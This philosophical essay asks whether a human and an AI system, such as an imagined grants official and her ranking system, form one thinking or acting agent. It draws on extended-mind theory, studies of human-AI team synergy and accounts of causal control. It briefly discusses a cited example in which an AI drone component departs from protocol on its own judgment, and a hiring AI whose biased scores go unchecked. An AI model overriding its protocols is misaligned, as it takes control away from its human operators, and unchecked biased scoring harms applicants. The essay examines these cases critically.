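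Redundancy seems a poor reason to deny that something is part of a system. The cockpit stores the same speeds on a card, on two dials and perhaps in both pilots' memories, and Hutchins regards this as one of its strengths. The agency problem is more serious for the grants office. The official is like Otto when she looks up an applicant. But when she reads down the ranking, the system has already chosen what she sees, so she is more like the model and the system is more like the app. Many present AI agents decide when to search a database, so they would pass the test that Digital Andy failed, and the thinker with the extended mind would be a machine.

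### Whose thinking is it?

Hutchins attributes the remembering to the cockpit, while Clark and Chalmers attribute the belief about the museum to Otto, who they say is best regarded as an extended system made up of a body and external resources. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* describes the extended mind as a theory about when a resource belongs to an individual's cognitive system, and distributed cognition as a theory about how people and artefacts coordinate cognitive work. If the official's mind extends into the grants system, there is no new agent. As in the first description of the office, one person uses an elaborate instrument, but the instrument is now part of her.

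Some writers use "extended mind" more broadly. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* distinguishes a narrow reading, in which things around a person become parts of that person's mind, from a broad one, in which a person and their environment form a hybrid system. Clark has tended to keep the person at the centre, describing cognition as "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes this view and challenges it by considering machines whose thinking extends into humans.

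That could happen in the grants office. The official visits applicants and writes down what she thinks. The system consults her notes whenever it produces a ranking, can always access them, and accepts them automatically. It uses her notes much as Otto uses his notebook, and it may meet the first three conditions better than she does. So we can't use those conditions to decide whether the system is part of the official's mind or she is part of the system's. Clark and Chalmers could assume the mind was Otto's because a notebook does nothing by itself. They allow that a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator might hold some of a person's beliefs, but they don't say what happens when each party relies on the other in this way.

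In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) treat the human as the owner of the extended thinking. They take the term "AI-extender" from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, who use it for devices that do a substantial part of a user's thinking but are not autonomous. They write A[E] for a person A extended by such a device E, and A+E for a collective agent made up of the two. A taxi driver who has always found her way around the city with a navigation app is an example of A[E], because she drives competently with the app and would be almost lost without it.

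In one thought experiment by Telakivi and colleagues, Riku can't read other people's emotions, so he often fails to notice that he has upset someone. A smart helmet that recognizes emotions lets him take other people's feelings into account. In another, Reko uses an AI assistant to organize his busy days. It schedules his tasks, drafts his messages and tells him what to give up, until he feels that he no longer makes his own decisions. Telakivi and colleagues find it natural to say that Riku and his helmet together are a moral agent in situations where Riku alone was not. They find it more natural to describe Reko as an agent whom the technology is suppressing. Yet the person and the device may be equally closely connected in both cases. They conclude that what makes up a thinking process and what makes up an agent are separate questions, although an agent needs the right cognitive abilities.

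They propose that the capacities that make someone a moral agent belong to that agent, wherever those capacities are located. One worry is that this counts helpful devices as parts of people and harmful ones as outside interference, even though a bad memory belongs to a person just as much as a good one. But the proposal does fit the ordinary distinction between having a poor memory and being manipulated. The system may have been part of the official's own thinking in the first months, when it allowed her to compare hundreds of applications, and outside interference later, when it chose the forty she would see.

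There is a simpler reason to doubt that she and the system form an A[E]. An extender is not autonomous, but the grants system scores applications she never opens, learns from her notes and deals with cases nobody anticipated. If that counts as autonomy, A+E describes the office better, and we still have to ask whether the two agents together form a single agent.

### Collective agents under human control

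Some designers treat the person and the machine as two thinkers from the outset. In *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*, Xu and Gao (2024) build on Erik Hollnagel and David Woods's theory of joint cognitive systems. Xu and Gao model the AI system on its human partner. Each perceives the situation, works out what it means and predicts what will happen next, and an interface helps them share their understanding, task and decisions. Xu and Gao think that in a car that still needs a driver, for example, having the two pass jobs back and forth would be better than leaving the driver to supervise.

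Xu and Gao write that the human and the AI system "function as a whole", but also that the human leads the team and has ultimate authority. The two statements are compatible because, like others in the joint-activity camp, they treat the whole as a unit of performance and not as an agent. (They offer the framework as a proposal that still needs testing.)

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* goes further and argues that the whole formed by people and machines can be an agent. Its first criterion, goal alignment, requires people to specify human values well and to have some assurance that the machine will reliably act on them. The machine does not have to understand those values. The second, functional complementarity, requires each part to supply something the other lacks, as when an AI system detects patterns in thousands of scans and a doctor understands the patient's circumstances.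 The third, stable interactivity, requires the parts to keep adjusting to each other. For example, a radiologist learns what the system's confidence levels mean and where it tends to go wrong, while the system refines its processing in response to feedback.

The paper excludes calculators and search engines by counting a contribution as part of the collective's thinking, or "constitutive", only if it comes from a component that is both inseparable from the way the system processes information and indispensable to it. Other contributions are "instrumental". The parts must also influence each other continuously, so that their thinking merges instead of running in parallel.

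However, indispensability is a strange test of whether something is part of a system. The paper cites Hutchins's cockpit with approval, but the crew could do without the speed card, since the operating manual contains the same figures. By this test, the card isn't part of the cockpit's memory, although it is one of the best examples of what Hutchins meant. The grants system can't run without electricity, but nobody thinks the electricity supply helps choose the grants.

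The paper's statements about control raise a different difficulty. It says that humans in a hybrid collective agent remain agents themselves and keep continuous control over the system's goals by adjusting the AI component. This is supposed to distinguish such systems from a human body, whose cells are not agents. But the paper also says that collective agency does not reduce to the agency of the parts, and it endorses the view that the system's goals and beliefs belong to the whole network of interactions rather than to any one component.

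Whether these claims fit together depends on what "control" means. Shareholders can vote to change a company's purpose, but until they do, the company may pursue goals that few of them share. If the official has this kind of power, the pair could have goals of its own that she can change. But the paper describes *continuous* control. If her goals determine the pair's goals at every moment, anyone who knows her goals also knows the pair's, and the pair's goals do reduce to hers. The pair might still remember and calculate in ways that neither member does, as the cockpit does. It would then think collectively without having goals of its own, which seems much closer to A[E] than to a new agent.

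The paper's main example doesn't resolve this. During a flood, a team of drones and human operators has to choose between evacuating people and dealing with a fire. The AI component departs from the protocol and puts the evacuation first, and the paper describes this flexible response as showing genuine agency. But if the AI component made the choice, it is the obvious agent. If the operators could have called the drones back and decided not to, they acted too. A better example would be a change of plan that neither the operators' goals nor the machine's could explain.

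The paper also describes a hiring committee whose AI system marks down applicants from certain groups. The members stop checking its scores, and the results become more discriminatory than their own judgments would have been. The paper calls this added discrimination a genuine emergent property. It may well be, but the committee could have produced it without aiming at it, so it is not evidence of a collective goal.

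### Being connected and being a part

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think that arguments for extended minds confuse being connected to a thinking process with being part of one. In their joke, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Clark replies that nobody has to say the pencil thinks. A single neuron doesn't think either, yet it can be part of something that does, so we should look at the role the pencil or neuron plays in the larger system.

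That answers the joke, but it leaves open which roles count. Adams and Aizawa suggest that real thinking uses representations that have meaning in their own right, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people use it in a certain way. An AI system less obviously fails this test, since nobody assigned meanings to most of its internal states. *Cognitive Integration* concedes that language models have only derived meaning, but argues that this should not decide whether the whole system is an agent. The dispute matters less for Hutchins, who draws the boundary of the cockpit system around a task and doesn't need to show that the speed card belongs to anyone's mind.

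Robert Rupert raises a different objection, now known as cognitive bloat. If everything that contributes to a person's thinking is part of that person's mind, then the mind of a scholar who looks something up online includes Google's and Wikipedia's servers. The conditions of reliance, easy access and trust rule out most such cases, but a heavy user of an AI assistant might meet all three. Rupert adds that human memory has peculiarities that notebooks lack. For example, old memories interfere with new ones, and people remember information better if they came up with it themselves. A theory that groups memories and notebooks together may therefore explain very little about either.

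Clark and Chalmers can say that such differences are shallow. When the Terminator in the film remembers something, the information appears as text before his eyes, and we still call it remembering. *Cognitive Integration* instead argues that an AI system is not passive like a notebook, because the user's feedback reshapes it and its predictions reshape what the user thinks. This shows that the system is active, but not that it works like human memory, and Rupert's point was about the latter. The reply also creates a problem, because the more an AI system does for itself, the more it resembles a second agent rather than a part of the first. As AI systems improve, the case for counting them as part of the official gets weaker, even if the case for counting the two as a team gets stronger.

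Other philosophers have looked for an experimental test of whether something is part of a larger system. The best known is mutual manipulability, which Carl Craver developed to describe how neuroscientists identify the working parts of a mechanism. Something passes the test if changing it changes what the whole system does, and if putting the system to work changes what that thing does. For example, damage to the hippocampus, a region of the brain, impairs memory, and giving someone something to memorize makes the hippocampus more active. The speed bugs also pass. If someone moves a bug by 20 knots, the crew may extend the slats at the wrong speed, and if the crew prepares to land at a different weight, the bugs move.

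The grants system also passes the test, since changing its scores changes which projects get money, and a new funding round makes it start scoring. Unfortunately, the applicants pass too, even though they are not part of the office. If they stop proposing small projects, the office funds fewer of them, and when the office favours small projects, they propose more. Defenders of the test can reply that a real part is active during the process, while the applicants react after the office has acted. But the official also reacts after the system has acted, since she reads its finished ranking. Craver's own version of the test applies only to things already inside the mechanism, so we can't use it to decide where the mechanism ends.

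Telakivi and colleagues accept the critics' conclusion that this kind of analysis can't settle the matter alone, because one can often describe a device equally well as part of a thinking process or as an outside influence on it. They prefer to decide case by case, based on why we are asking. Someone who wants to prevent errors in the grants office should probably consider the system, the notes and the official together. Someone who wants to know whether the official is still making her own decisions needs to consider her separately from the system, at least at first.

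### From thinking to having goals

Even if all these objections fail, and the official and the system think as a single unit, they might not be one agent. An agent needs goals as well as representations. The cockpit has something like a goal, because on final approach the pilot who isn't flying calls out whenever the speed strays more than five knots from the target, and the pilot flying corrects it. The table-top robot has about as much of a goal when it keeps bottles upright. But if fog closes the runway, the crew decides with the airline and air traffic control whether to wait or fly to another city, and the cards and speed bugs play no part in that decision. The cockpit then remembers the speeds for wherever they land.

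Requiring a system's goals to originate within it would be too strict. Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, calls intelligence "heteronomous" when it serves a purpose that came from elsewhere and "autonomous" when it serves one it gave itself. Noller regards AI as an extension of human agency, partly because the data it learns from already reflect human purposes. But an agent can pursue an end it did not choose, like the decorator whose employer sent her to paint a house. The relevant questions about the grants office are where its goals are now and what keeps them in place.

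Suppose researchers traced the office's preference for small projects and found it spread across the official's notes, her habit of stopping after forty applications, and the system's scores. This would be good evidence that the official and the system share a memory. But the researchers would have found the same thing if the office had developed the preference by accident, so tracing where a preference is stored can't replace the earlier test of changing the circumstances and seeing whether the office acts to keep the preference.

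## Measuring whether a team does more than its members

Researchers can measure how good the grants office's choices are without settling whose thinking produces them. They have measured many other human-AI teams, and they use "synergy" for two different findings. One is that a team performs better than any of its members. The other is that the members together carry information that none carries alone. Either finding could seem to favour treating the team as a single agent.

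### Better than the human, or better than both

A team achieves *augmentation* if it does better than the human alone, and *synergy in performance* if it does better than its best member alone. Augmentation can come from mere copying. If an AI system is right 73% of the time and a person 55%, the person gains 18 percentage points by accepting every answer, but the team does no better than the AI system alone.

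Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, corrected for small samples. On average, teams did better than humans alone by 0.64, but worse than their better member working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

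The losses came in decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options (−0.27). In creation tasks, where they produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, the estimate was +0.19, but it was based on only 34 comparisons and the true effect could be zero. Which member was stronger mattered more than the type of task. When the human was better alone, teams outperformed the human by 0.46, and when the AI was better alone, they fell short of the AI by 0.54.

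One group of experimenters tested several tasks using the same interface and an AI system that was equally accurate on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

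Most of those experiments involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. By late October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams beat humans alone by 0.53 and fell short of their better member by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. Teams came closer to synergy when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, as in the two-member office where the official judges competence and the system judges need. The studies differ in other ways too, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

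The pattern from 2024 suggests that synergy will become harder to achieve as AI systems outperform people at more tasks. But both analyses require a score for the human working alone, so they exclude tasks that no human can attempt alone, where a team might have the most to gain.

Experimenters may also have given people too little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants saw the AI's explanations but never learned the right answers, teams fell short of their better member by 0.31. When participants got both explanations and answers, teams beat their better member by an estimated 0.30, although the uncertainty range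 includes zero. None of the studies varied this feedback experimentally, so the comparison is only suggestive. The official in the grants office is like the participants who never learned the right answers, because she never finds out how the projects she refused would have turned out.

### Who wins the disagreements

Suppose a human and an AI answer yes-or-no questions as a team, and the team always adopts an answer they agree on. When they disagree, siding with one member gives the team an extra correct answer relative to the other if that choice is right, and one fewer if it is wrong. The team is therefore more accurate than both members exactly when, in disagreements, it is right more often than wrong both when it sides with the human and when it sides with the AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove this in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* and extend it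 to teams that sometimes reject an answer both members gave.

They then looked at seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, and then gave a final one. Three showed synergy. The table compares two of these with one that did not.

| | Doctor alone | AI alone | Final diagnosis | Doctor kept own view: right / wrong | Doctor switched to AI's view: right / wrong |
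|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Bowel endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

In all four studies without synergy, the AI was the stronger member. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts indicate that doctors overruled the AI too readily. In each of the four studies, doctors who kept their own view against the AI were wrong more often than right, and doctors wrongly kept their view at least five times as often as they wrongly adopted the AI's.

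The grants office could not run this analysis on its existing records, even if it knew which projects deserved money. The official reads the ranking before she forms a view, so nobody knows what she would have chosen without it.

### Members that make different mistakes

Combining several people's judgments helps most when they make different mistakes. If three diagnosticians are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is also right 80% of the time. Real committees fall between these two cases. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Simulated committees of these people were right 70.5% of the time, but would have reached 75.6% if their errors had been independent.

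Physicians and language models often make different diagnostic errors, so combining their answers can improve accuracy. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had submitted for 2,133 written cases, and gave the same cases to five language models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They combined the lists with a formula that gave more weight to diagnoses near the top of a list and to more accurate sources. Four of the five models did better than the average physician, but adding a single physician improved the results of all five. Depending on the model, its list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those. Two models were more likely to give the same diagnosis than a model and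 a physician were, especially when both were wrong.

This is synergy in performance, but the physicians and the models never communicated. The physicians entered their answers in an app, and the researchers later combined them with the models' answers. A group can therefore outperform any one member even if its members don't know that the group exists.

Close cooperation may even reduce the benefit. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on networks of people, AI agents or both, and concludes that people and machines complement each other only when their errors are sufficiently unrelated and people trust the machine neither too much nor too little. A mixed group can easily lose this variety in its errors, because an operator can fill the network with near-identical copies of one AI agent. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de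 Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, found that people who use AI also create slightly more similar work. In the grants office, the system has learned the official's taste, so its mistakes probably resemble hers more than they did in the first month, and its agreement with her is now weaker evidence that she is right.

Hemmatian and colleagues also describe a "centaur unit", a person and an AI system so closely coupled that they act as one node in a network. They expect a network of these units to reach agreement faster than a network of the same size with separate nodes, and to correct some errors within each unit. That would be a good reason to represent the pair as one node, but it would not show that the pair is a single agent.

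### Information that only the pair carries

Performance scores don't show how the members' contributions fit together, so some researchers use information theory to study this. The *mutual information* between two things is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

Suppose that the grants office sends an inspector to an applicant exactly when the official and the system disagree. Each says "yes" (1) to half of all applicants, independently of the other. This is the exclusive-or rule:

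| Official | System | Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Before an applicant learns either answer, the chance of an inspection is one half, so there is one bit of uncertainty. If the applicant learns that the official said "yes", the chance is still one half, because the inspection also depends on the system's answer. The official's answer alone therefore gives zero bits of information about the inspection, and so does the system's. The two answers together determine whether the inspector will come, so together they give one bit. That bit is synergistic, because neither answer provides any of it alone.

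If the system instead always copied the official, and the office sent an inspector whenever they said "yes", each answer would carry 1 bit and so would the two together. The information would then be *redundant*. If the inspector followed the official's answer alone, and the system answered independently, the information would be *unique* to the official. Most real cases are mixtures, and *partial information decomposition* divides what two sources tell us about an outcome into four parts:

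total = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

The data give only three figures: the information in the first source, in the second, and in both together. Researchers therefore need another rule to determine the four parts. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, mostly use a simple one that sets the redundant part equal to the information in whichever source carries less.

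This rule can count information as synergistic even when the parts are unconnected. Suppose two unconnected lamps are each equally likely to be on or off, and neither ever changes. Each lamp's present state gives one bit about the future state of the pair, and both states together give two bits. The rule counts one bit as redundant, none as unique to either lamp, and the other as synergistic, although it seems obvious that each lamp contributes one bit of its own. Riedl and Rosas accept that the rule doesn't suit every setting. A positive score therefore means little until we know what unconnected parts would have scored.

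### When a group of language models is more than a collection

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used such decompositions to ask whether several AI agents form more than a collection of individuals. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses and didn't know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react in the same way, the total jumps back and forth past the target, so they need to take different roles.

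Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a fictional character with an occupation, personality and values. In the third, each received a character and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

One test compared how well the group's present error predicted its next error with the sum of what each agent's guess predicted on its own. Taking all the groups together, the group's error was the better predictor in all three conditions. Another test measured how much any three agents' guesses jointly revealed about the group's next error. The result was close to zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive in the third. Riedl concludes that the instruction turned loose aggregates into integrated, goal-directed groups.

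Riedl compared the real data with shuffled versions to rule out effects like that of the lamps. One shuffle shifts each agent's guesses in time, which keeps the agent's own habits but breaks its alignment with the others. Two unchanging lamps would score just as high after this shift, so they would fail this test.

The results are weaker evidence of a group agent than Riedl's language suggests. Groups in the third condition did not solve the task significantly more often than the others. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better, presumably because members need a common aim as well as different roles. On the first test, only about 3.5% of individual groups gave a significant result, no more than expected by chance, although the pooled result was very strong. The method can therefore provide evidence about hundreds of similar groups taken together,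 but little about any single group. Riedl also points out that synergy arises in much simpler systems, such as models of contagion, and cautions against treating it as a sign of sophisticated thought.

### Applying the test to a person and a machine

To apply this method to the grants office, a researcher would have to decide what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, and over what period. The parts might be the official's notes and the system's scores, and the outcome might be the next month's grants. The researcher would also need many rounds, preferably from many similar offices, but this office has only one official working with one system and eight months of records.

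For the pair to show synergy, the official and the system would also have to differ. Riedl and Rosas stress that perfectly synchronized parts can provide only redundant information. As the system's rankings come to match the official's taste, the pair may look increasingly like a single agent while its synergy falls towards zero.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) provides some evidence of synergistic information in human-AI pairs. In the study, 667 people answered questions alone and with an AI system. Working with GPT-4o raised their scores by 29 percentage points, and working with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised them by 23. These gains are measured against the human alone, so they show augmentation. People who were better at inferring others' perspectives did better with the AI, but not when working alone.

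Riedl and Rosas argue that the same data also show synergy. On questions that the AI could not solve alone, people did better with it than without it. They reason that the improvement can't come from information unique to the AI, since it had no correct answer to give. But an AI system that fails a question can still provide information about the answer. If it reliably picks a wrong option out of four, anyone who knows this can rule that option out. Riedl and Rosas also report that a direct decomposition of the data found synergy, so their case doesn't depend entirely on this step.

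They also count it as synergy when the AI merely prompts people to use something they already knew, because that knowledge affects the result only when the person and the AI are both present. By this standard, a patient and an alarm clock that reminds her to take a pill also have synergy. The researchers find signs that only the humans in these pairs were adapting, so the results may not apply to the grants office, where the official and the system both adapt.

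### Feeling in control

Researchers could also ask the official whether she feels that she and the system control the funding together. Psychologists call the feeling of bringing about an outcome the *sense of agency*. It affects how people work, but it depends on what they believe about their partner as well as on what the partner does.

An experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, which Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) describe in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, separates these two influences. Participants repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Some played with a human and others with a bot, and the researchers told some participants the truth about which it was and misled the rest. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when people knew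 they were bots. The experiment measured cooperation, not the sense of agency, but it shows that a label can change how people respond to the same partner.

A feeling of joint control could mislead in a similar way. The rankings now match the official's taste, but she would notice the same match whether the system had learned from her, the rankings had gradually changed what she likes, or both. She may be unable to tell which happened. In another experiment that Yasseri and colleagues describe, pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles, some with automated steering or braking. The experimenters tracked the drivers' concessions round by round and observed what they did after the assistance stopped, which revealed effects on their willingness to give way to each other. The grants office would likewise learn more by changing something and recording what happens than by asking the official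 how it feels.

### Why synergy is not agency

If a safe opens only when two managers both turn their keys, the pair of keys has synergy in performance. It also has synergistic information. If each manager independently turns up on half of all days, the safe can be opened on a quarter of them, which leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether it can be opened on a given day. Learning whether one particular manager is in removes 0.31 bits on average, and learning about both removes all of it. By the rule that Riedl and Rosas use, half a bit is synergistic. But the safe has no goal. If a manager loses a key, the safe does nothing to get itself opened another way, whereas even the table-top robot tries a different grip when a bottle lies at an awkward angle.

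A group can also acquire a tendency that none of its members had, even when the group isn't pursuing a goal. Hemmatian and colleagues report an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which language-model agents with no individual bias developed a strong shared bias by interacting repeatedly.

An ability that a group keeps across many tasks would be a better sign of something that belongs to the group itself. Groups of people who do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others, and Cui and Yasseri (2024) report in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* that this general ability isn't strongly correlated with the members' average intelligence or with that of the most intelligent member. Such an ability is closer to the flexibility that agents need, but a group can have it without having any goals of its own, as a team of consultants might when it solves whatever problem a client brings.

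A group agent doesn't have to outperform its members either. A city council may plan roads less well than its best engineer would alone, because it has to consult people who know less. It can still have a transport policy, notice when the policy is failing, and find another way to reduce traffic. So the fact that human-AI teams on average do worse than their better member is not evidence against group agency. If the official chose better projects by herself than the office does, her employer would have a reason to let her decide alone, but the office might still be an agent.

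## When control belongs to the whole and to neither part

If someone asks who controls the funding, a colleague of the official might answer, "Neither of them." This could mean any of the following:

- Neither the official nor the system could have produced the result alone.
- Neither the official's goals nor the system's goals explain the result.
- The pair has a goal of its own, which explains the result and keeps it steady when the official or the system changes.

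A goal would amount to group control only if it belonged to the pair and worked in this way. Under the other two answers, it is unclear whether anything is in control.

### Results that nobody controls

Suppose every payment needs approval from both the official and the system. One year she approves only rural projects, the system approves only urban ones, and in December all the money is still in the bank. The money would have gone out if either had approved the other's projects, so it took both to produce the deadlock. Neither wanted it, so neither one's goals explain it alone. But their goals together explain it completely, so a goal belonging to the pair would explain nothing more.

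The grants office's drift towards small projects may likewise have needed both members without being a goal of either one, or of the pair.

A market is harder to tell apart from a group with a goal, because it can be stable. No farmer sets the price of wheat, and no farmer or baker is aiming for that price. Yet if one farmer goes bankrupt, the others sell a little more and the price barely moves, as if the market were compensating. The difference is that when someone changes a group's target, the members act to reach the new one, whereas traders don't bring about a new price because someone has set it. If a government orders farmers to sell at half the usual price, they grow less wheat, bakers want more, and there is a shortage.

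### How a team's goal could matter

Even in a well-organized team, people and machines do all the work of reading applications and sending money, so it is not obvious what a team goal could add. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's theory of *program explanation* offers one answer. Suppose water boils in a closed glass container and the glass cracks. The impact of one molecule, or a small cluster of them, cracked it, but if that molecule had missed, another would have done the same, because the water was boiling. Jackson and Pettit say that the boiling "programs for" the crack. On their view, the boiling does not itself crack the glass, but someone who knew only about the one molecule would not realize that the glass was going to crack anyway.

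In *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control*, Szigeti explains how Pettit and others apply this to groups. A group adopts a goal, such as helping the poor, and divides the work so that if one member fails to do their part, another steps in. The members' actions bring about the result, and the group's goal programs for it. This would also explain how a group can keep pursuing the same goal while its members come and go.

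Boiling water can program for a result but has no goals, so programming for a result does not make something an agent. Szigeti separately objects that a group's goal can't make the group responsible for an outcome if the goal causes nothing. An agent controls an outcome if it is up to that agent whether it happens, which means that the outcome comes about through the agent's own agency. A goal that causes nothing doesn't explain where the outcome came from in the way responsibility requires. Szigeti also points out that supporters of the theory keep using causal language, such as saying that a program "ensures" an effect.

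### Causes at the right level

List and Menzies argue in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* that higher-level facts can be causes in their own right. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim denies this on the basis of an *exclusion principle*: if one property is enough to cause an effect, then no other property that supervenes on it also causes that effect. For a funding team, the principle would mean that the detailed state of the official, the system and their files, not the team's goal, causes the grants.

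List and Menzies start from the idea that causes make a difference. On their definition, F is a difference-maker for G if both of these hold:

1. In every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present.
2. In every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

They borrow an example from Stephen Yablo. A pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things sees a crimson card and pecks. Crimson is enough to make it peck, so Kim's principle implies that the card's redness caused nothing. But if the card had not been crimson, it might have been scarlet, and the pigeon would still have pecked. Crimson therefore fails condition 2, while red meets both conditions.

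A cause can be too broad as well as too specific. Suppose a drug cures people only at doses of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. "More than 50 mg" is too broad, because 100 mg would have failed, and "exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because 200 mg would have worked.

The same reasoning applies to goals. Researchers at Caltech recorded neurons in monkeys' brains and used them to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. They were right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They used average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing produce the same average. If the neurons had fired in another sequence that encoded the same intention, the monkey would still have reached for the same target. List and Menzies conclude that the intention, rather than the exact sequence, made the difference.

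A higher-level cause therefore excludes a lower-level one when the effect would still occur despite at least some small changes in the details that make up the higher-level property. A lower-level cause can also exclude a higher-level one. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson, the cause would be crimson rather than red, because the pigeon would not peck at a scarlet card.

Sometimes both levels count, but only if none of the nearest alternatives changes the details while keeping both the higher-level property and the effect. For example, the laboratory might own one red card, which is crimson, while all its other cards are green. If the card had not been crimson, it would not have been red either, so "red" and "crimson" each meet both conditions.

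Much depends on which alternatives are close enough to matter. List and Menzies leave that to the context. For a funding team, the obvious ones are changes it will probably face, such as a new official or an updated model.

Making a difference to an outcome is also not enough to control it if the connection is too fragile. David Lewis imagined writing a letter of recommendation that gets one candidate a job. A rival therefore takes a job in a distant city, marries there, and has descendants who would otherwise never have lived or died. Without the letter, those deaths would not have happened, but people hesitate to say that the letter caused them, because almost any change along the way would have broken the chain. The official's first approving note about a small project may have started the office's drift in the same way, without giving her any control over where it went.

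Kim would not accept this definition, because he takes causation to be production, a stronger relation than making a difference. List and Menzies reply that nobody has adequately explained what production is. One proposal, that a cause produces an effect if the effect reliably follows it under varied conditions, would imply that a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his not getting pregnant. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to their account and questions whether causes at two levels can both make the difference. If they can't, we would always have to choose between a team's goal and the details of its members as the cause, but we would still need some other reason to choose one over the other.

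### Four changes to a funding team

Another invented team, also made up of one official and one AI system, awards 100 grants a year to firms, with each member awarding 50. On their own, the official would give 22 of hers to small firms and the system would give 18. A shared file contains a working target of 40 grants for small firms. Neither member notices its own leanings, but each can see what the other has awarded and compensates if the total is heading away from the target.

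Researchers make four changes in separate years, and restore the original arrangement after each one.

| | Official's leaning | System's leaning | Target | Compensation | Grants to small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 22 | 18 | 40 | on | 40 |
| Change the official | 12 | 18 | 40 | on | 40 |
| Change the system | 22 | 13 | 40 | on | 40 |
| Change the target | 22 | 18 | 60 | on | 60 |
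| Change both members | 12 | 13 | 40 | off | 25 |

When the researchers bring in an official who favours large firms, the total stays at 40 because the system gives 28 of its own grants to small firms. So the official's leaning is not what keeps the total at 40. Alone, this result would fit the theory that the system is in control.

Changing the system counts against that theory, or at least against the idea that the system's leaning fixes the total. This time the official makes up the difference by giving 27 of her grants to small firms. But something outside the team could still fix the total. Perhaps a law reserves exactly 40 grants for small firms, or only 40 small firms ever apply.

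Raising the target to 60 rules out both explanations, because the total follows the target. It also distinguishes the team from a market, where traders would not bring about whatever price someone wrote down. Of the four changes, this is the best evidence that the team's target controls the total.

With compensation off and both members changed, the total is the sum of their leanings, 12 + 13 = 25, which shows that nothing else was holding it at 40. However, the researchers changed three things at once, so they should also try other combinations. With compensation off, the total should be 30 if they change only the official and 35 if they change only the system. If they change both members and leave compensation on, a total of 40 would show that the group can still reach its target with quite different members.

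In List and Menzies's terms, "the team has a target of 40" makes the difference, while "this official and this system, with these leanings, have a target of 40" is too specific to do so, like crimson. This assumes that the nearest alternative is a different target. If the nearest alternative were no target at all, the members' usual leanings would still add up to 40, and the target would fail condition 2.

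A sceptic could object that the members are merely backups for each other, like two guards who would each stop an intruder. Removing one guard changes nothing, but whichever guard stops the intruder is still a cause. List and Menzies set such cases aside. The objection is right about individual grants, since each member causes the grants it awards, but we need the target to explain why the two members back each other up at 40 in one year and at 60 in another.

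Compensation also has limits. If the official gave all 50 of her grants to small firms, the total would be at least 50, whatever the system did. The target controls the total only while each member can still compensate for the other's choices.

A thermostat connected to two heaters would pass similar tests. If one heater fails, the other runs longer, and if someone changes the setting, the temperature changes to match. So the four changes can show that a target is in control without showing that the team is an agent. *How to tell if a group is an agent* holds that, in practice, only evidence of how a group interacts with others can establish that the group is an agent.

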